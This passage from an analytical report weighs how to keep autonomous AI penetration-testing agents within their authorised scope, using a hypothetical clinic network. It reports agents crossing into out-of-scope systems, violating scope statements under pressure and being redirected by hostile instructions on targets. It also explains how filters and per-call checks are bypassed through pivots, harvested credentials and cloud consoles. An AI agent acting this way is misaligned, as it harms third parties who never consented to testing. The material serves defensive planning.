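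The two rules for finding the reachable set R also miss this case, because they follow only connections that a captured machine opens. A third rule should add y to R if x is in R, the agent can take over x, and y runs what it collects from x. The clinic would have to stop D from collecting instructions during the test.

The other technique is copying harmful software to removable drives, as Stuxnet did. This counts as an effect carried by others, but network filters can't detect a drive that someone moves by hand, so the clinic would have to ban removable drives on W and B.

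MITRE's *Updates* (2019) expanded the definition of lateral movement to cover access to cloud systems and services. If the clinic rents its servers, an administrator's key found on B might let the agent control D through the cloud provider's management website. The agent would be using the key at an outside service, but the damage would be to the clinic's own excluded system. Blocking the link from B to D doesn't prevent this.

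MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes a new version of the catalogue, released on 13 October, which adds techniques that focus on or use AI. Operators should therefore repeat the comparison against the current list.

ATT&CK can't reveal every gap, because it describes intruders, who have no authorized scope. It has no category for drift or for a forbidden action on a permitted machine. OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* covers these better, with separate requirements on redirects, changed name lookups, systems shared by several customers and business logic. But its requirements on lateral movement, credentials and business logic are in the second of three tiers, so a product could meet the basic tier without satisfying any of them. A buyer worried about pivoting should ask for the second tier.

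Sprocket Security also describes how an agent can take data out of scope without a network connection, by keeping notes from one customer's test and reading them during another's. The operator can prevent this by deleting the agent's stored data after each engagement.

### A small risk repeated many times

The earlier formula for repeated tool calls also applies to whole runs. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is:

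1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

That is 63 per cent, from an agent that behaves well 99 times out of 100.

To keep the chance of any violation in 100 runs below 5 per cent, an operator needs a violation rate of no more than about one in 1,950 runs. It would take about 5,840 consecutive runs without a violation to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is that low. If developers release a new model every few months, few operators could finish such a test before it was out of date.

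However, runs may not be independent. Suppose the 1 per cent comes entirely from faulty instructions, which one engagement in 100 has, and the agent always violates the scope in those engagements. An operator who makes 100 runs in a single engagement then has a 1 per cent chance that every run violates the scope and a 99 per cent chance that none does. The average is still one violation per 100 runs, the same as for independent runs. But here one careful reading of the instructions could remove the whole risk, whereas it might achieve nothing if the runs were independent.

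### Combining two controls

Suppose agents attempt 100 crossings. Sixty are direct contacts from A, and the other 40 are pivots, found credentials and so on. A filter stops the 60 direct contacts and leaves 40 crossings. An instruction stops 70 of the 100 and leaves 30. With both in place, the number left depends on which crossings the instruction stops.

| Controls | Direct crossings left | Other crossings left | Total left |
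|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Filter only | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Instruction that stops 70% of each type | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Filter and that instruction | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Instruction that stops 58 direct and 12 others | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| Filter and that instruction | 0 | 28 | 28 |

If the two controls fail independently, only 12 crossings get through. The other instruction also stops 70 of the 100, but 28 still get through when the filter is added. If the operator knows only that the filter stops the 60 direct crossings and the instruction stops 70 of the 100, anywhere from 0 to 30 could get through both.

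For many scope statements, the result is probably nearer 28 than 12. A typical statement is mainly a list of addresses, which clearly rules out connecting to D but barely covers passwords or shared folders. The instruction and the filter then mostly stop the same crossings. The instruction would add more if the operator wrote it to cover the crossings that the filter can't stop.

One mistake can also make two controls fail together. Suppose the network set-up is wrong in one engagement in 20, and the prompt gives the agent false information equally often. Both failures would occur in one engagement in 400 if the mistakes were independent, but in one in 20 if they came from the same mistaken belief about the environment.

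Something like this happened in the exercises that Irregular supplied. The mistaken belief that the environment was sealed led to both an unchecked internet connection and a false prompt. A wrong entry in the scope list similarly affects every control that uses the list, as with Escape's three layers.

Noumi and colleagues find the same weakness in a different check, which uses two scorers in a row to decide whether an attack on an AI model has succeeded. The second scorer removes many of the first one's errors, but the pair is no better than one scorer if both tend to make the same errors. An operator who uses a second model to review an agent's calls should expect the same problem, particularly if the reviewer relies on the agent's own account of who owns a machine.

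Operators can measure how much two controls overlap. Caldwell and colleagues suggest keeping the model fixed in ScopeBench and changing the controls around it, such as a check before each call or a restricted set of tools. Running the same tasks with neither control, each control alone and both together would show how many additional crossings the second control prevents. So far they have compared only models. A benchmark can't reveal mistaken assumptions about a particular client's network, so someone who didn't write the scope list still has to check who owns each system and test the connections.

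### The case for relying mainly on instructions

The best argument for instructions is that they apply unconditionally to every kind of crossing. They also continue to apply after the agent moves to B, where the filter on A does not. Other controls achieve similar coverage only by restricting the test. The wrapper works only if the agent has no shell, a restriction most developers of testing agents have rejected, and the clinic's firewall has to block links that the clinic may be paying to have tested.

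Human testers already work with an unrestricted computer and a signed document that sets their scope. The agents that Lin and colleagues tested on a university network were set up similarly, with full administrator rights on their own machine and a university account that the prompt told them to use "only within the in-scope addresses above". None went out of scope. Newer models generally follow scope statements better than older ones. If that continues, strict technical limits could eventually do more harm, by making agents miss findings, than they prevent.

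However, human testers risk prison and the loss of their careers, and Lin and colleagues had someone watching the agents at all times. Newer models have improved, but by amounts that vary a lot between tests, and one in 1,950 is still far below the violation rates that developers and AISI have measured under pressure. Cheaper and more capable agents will also be run more often, which offsets part of any improvement in the rate.

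Instructions can cover a broad range of lateral movement, which is a reason to write them carefully but doesn't justify leaving out a network filter. If the filter's list is correct, it blocks only out-of-scope connections and so doesn't restrict the authorised test.

### The case for relying mainly on enforcement

Noumi and colleagues make the strongest case for enforcing scope outside the model. They argue that if a separate program checks the target of every call, no out-of-scope call can run, even if an attacker controls the model completely. They conclude: "No security property this system needs can be enforced by a prompt."

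The paper gives three reasons why a prompt fails, and better wording can't fully remove any of them. The model chooses its words partly at random, text on the target may contain hostile instructions, and long runs push older material out of the context. In the paper's example, a model can take in 200,000 tokens, fixed instructions use 12,000 and each phase of the test adds 28,000, so the record of the first phase drops out during the seventh.

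In this example, the scope statement stays in the agent's context because it is part of the fixed instructions, but the agent loses evidence it needs to apply the statement, such as an early discovery that a server belongs to the laboratory. Saving a 1,500-token summary of each phase instead would make room for about 125 phases, but this helps only if the summaries record who owns the server. An outbound filter doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

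However, the check that Noumi and colleagues describe only compares the target named in each call with a list. It would allow an agent to use the physiotherapist's password at S, delete bookings on B or make B connect to D, because S and B are permitted targets. The chance of an out-of-scope call is zero only if scope means a list of machines, but a client's scope also covers accounts, data and actions. Operators can enforce more of that scope by removing the shell and closing links, but the test then finds less.

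Sprocket Security recommends enforcement in code when an action is high-risk and needs no judgement, when its consequences are irreversible, or when wrongly allowing it would cause severe harm. It considers instructions necessary for boundaries too vague to program, but never a substitute for code where the stakes are high. This rule is sensible, but many boundary crossings are high-stakes and also need judgement. For example, opening the physiotherapist's records could cause severe harm, and deciding whether a login is the physiotherapist's or the agent's can take judgement.

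The clinic signed the agreement, and it can accept a small chance that the agent deletes some bookings on B, especially if it has a backup. The laboratory, the text-message company and the physiotherapist have accepted no risk, so the operator and the clinic should enforce the boundaries that protect them wherever they can, even if the agent rarely violates its instructions. Together, the operator and the clinic can close most of the routes to these third parties with a filter on A, blocks at the edge of the clinic's network and a login rule at S. Instructions can then govern what the agent does inside the clinic's own systems, where they are often the only control that doesn't also stop the authorised test.
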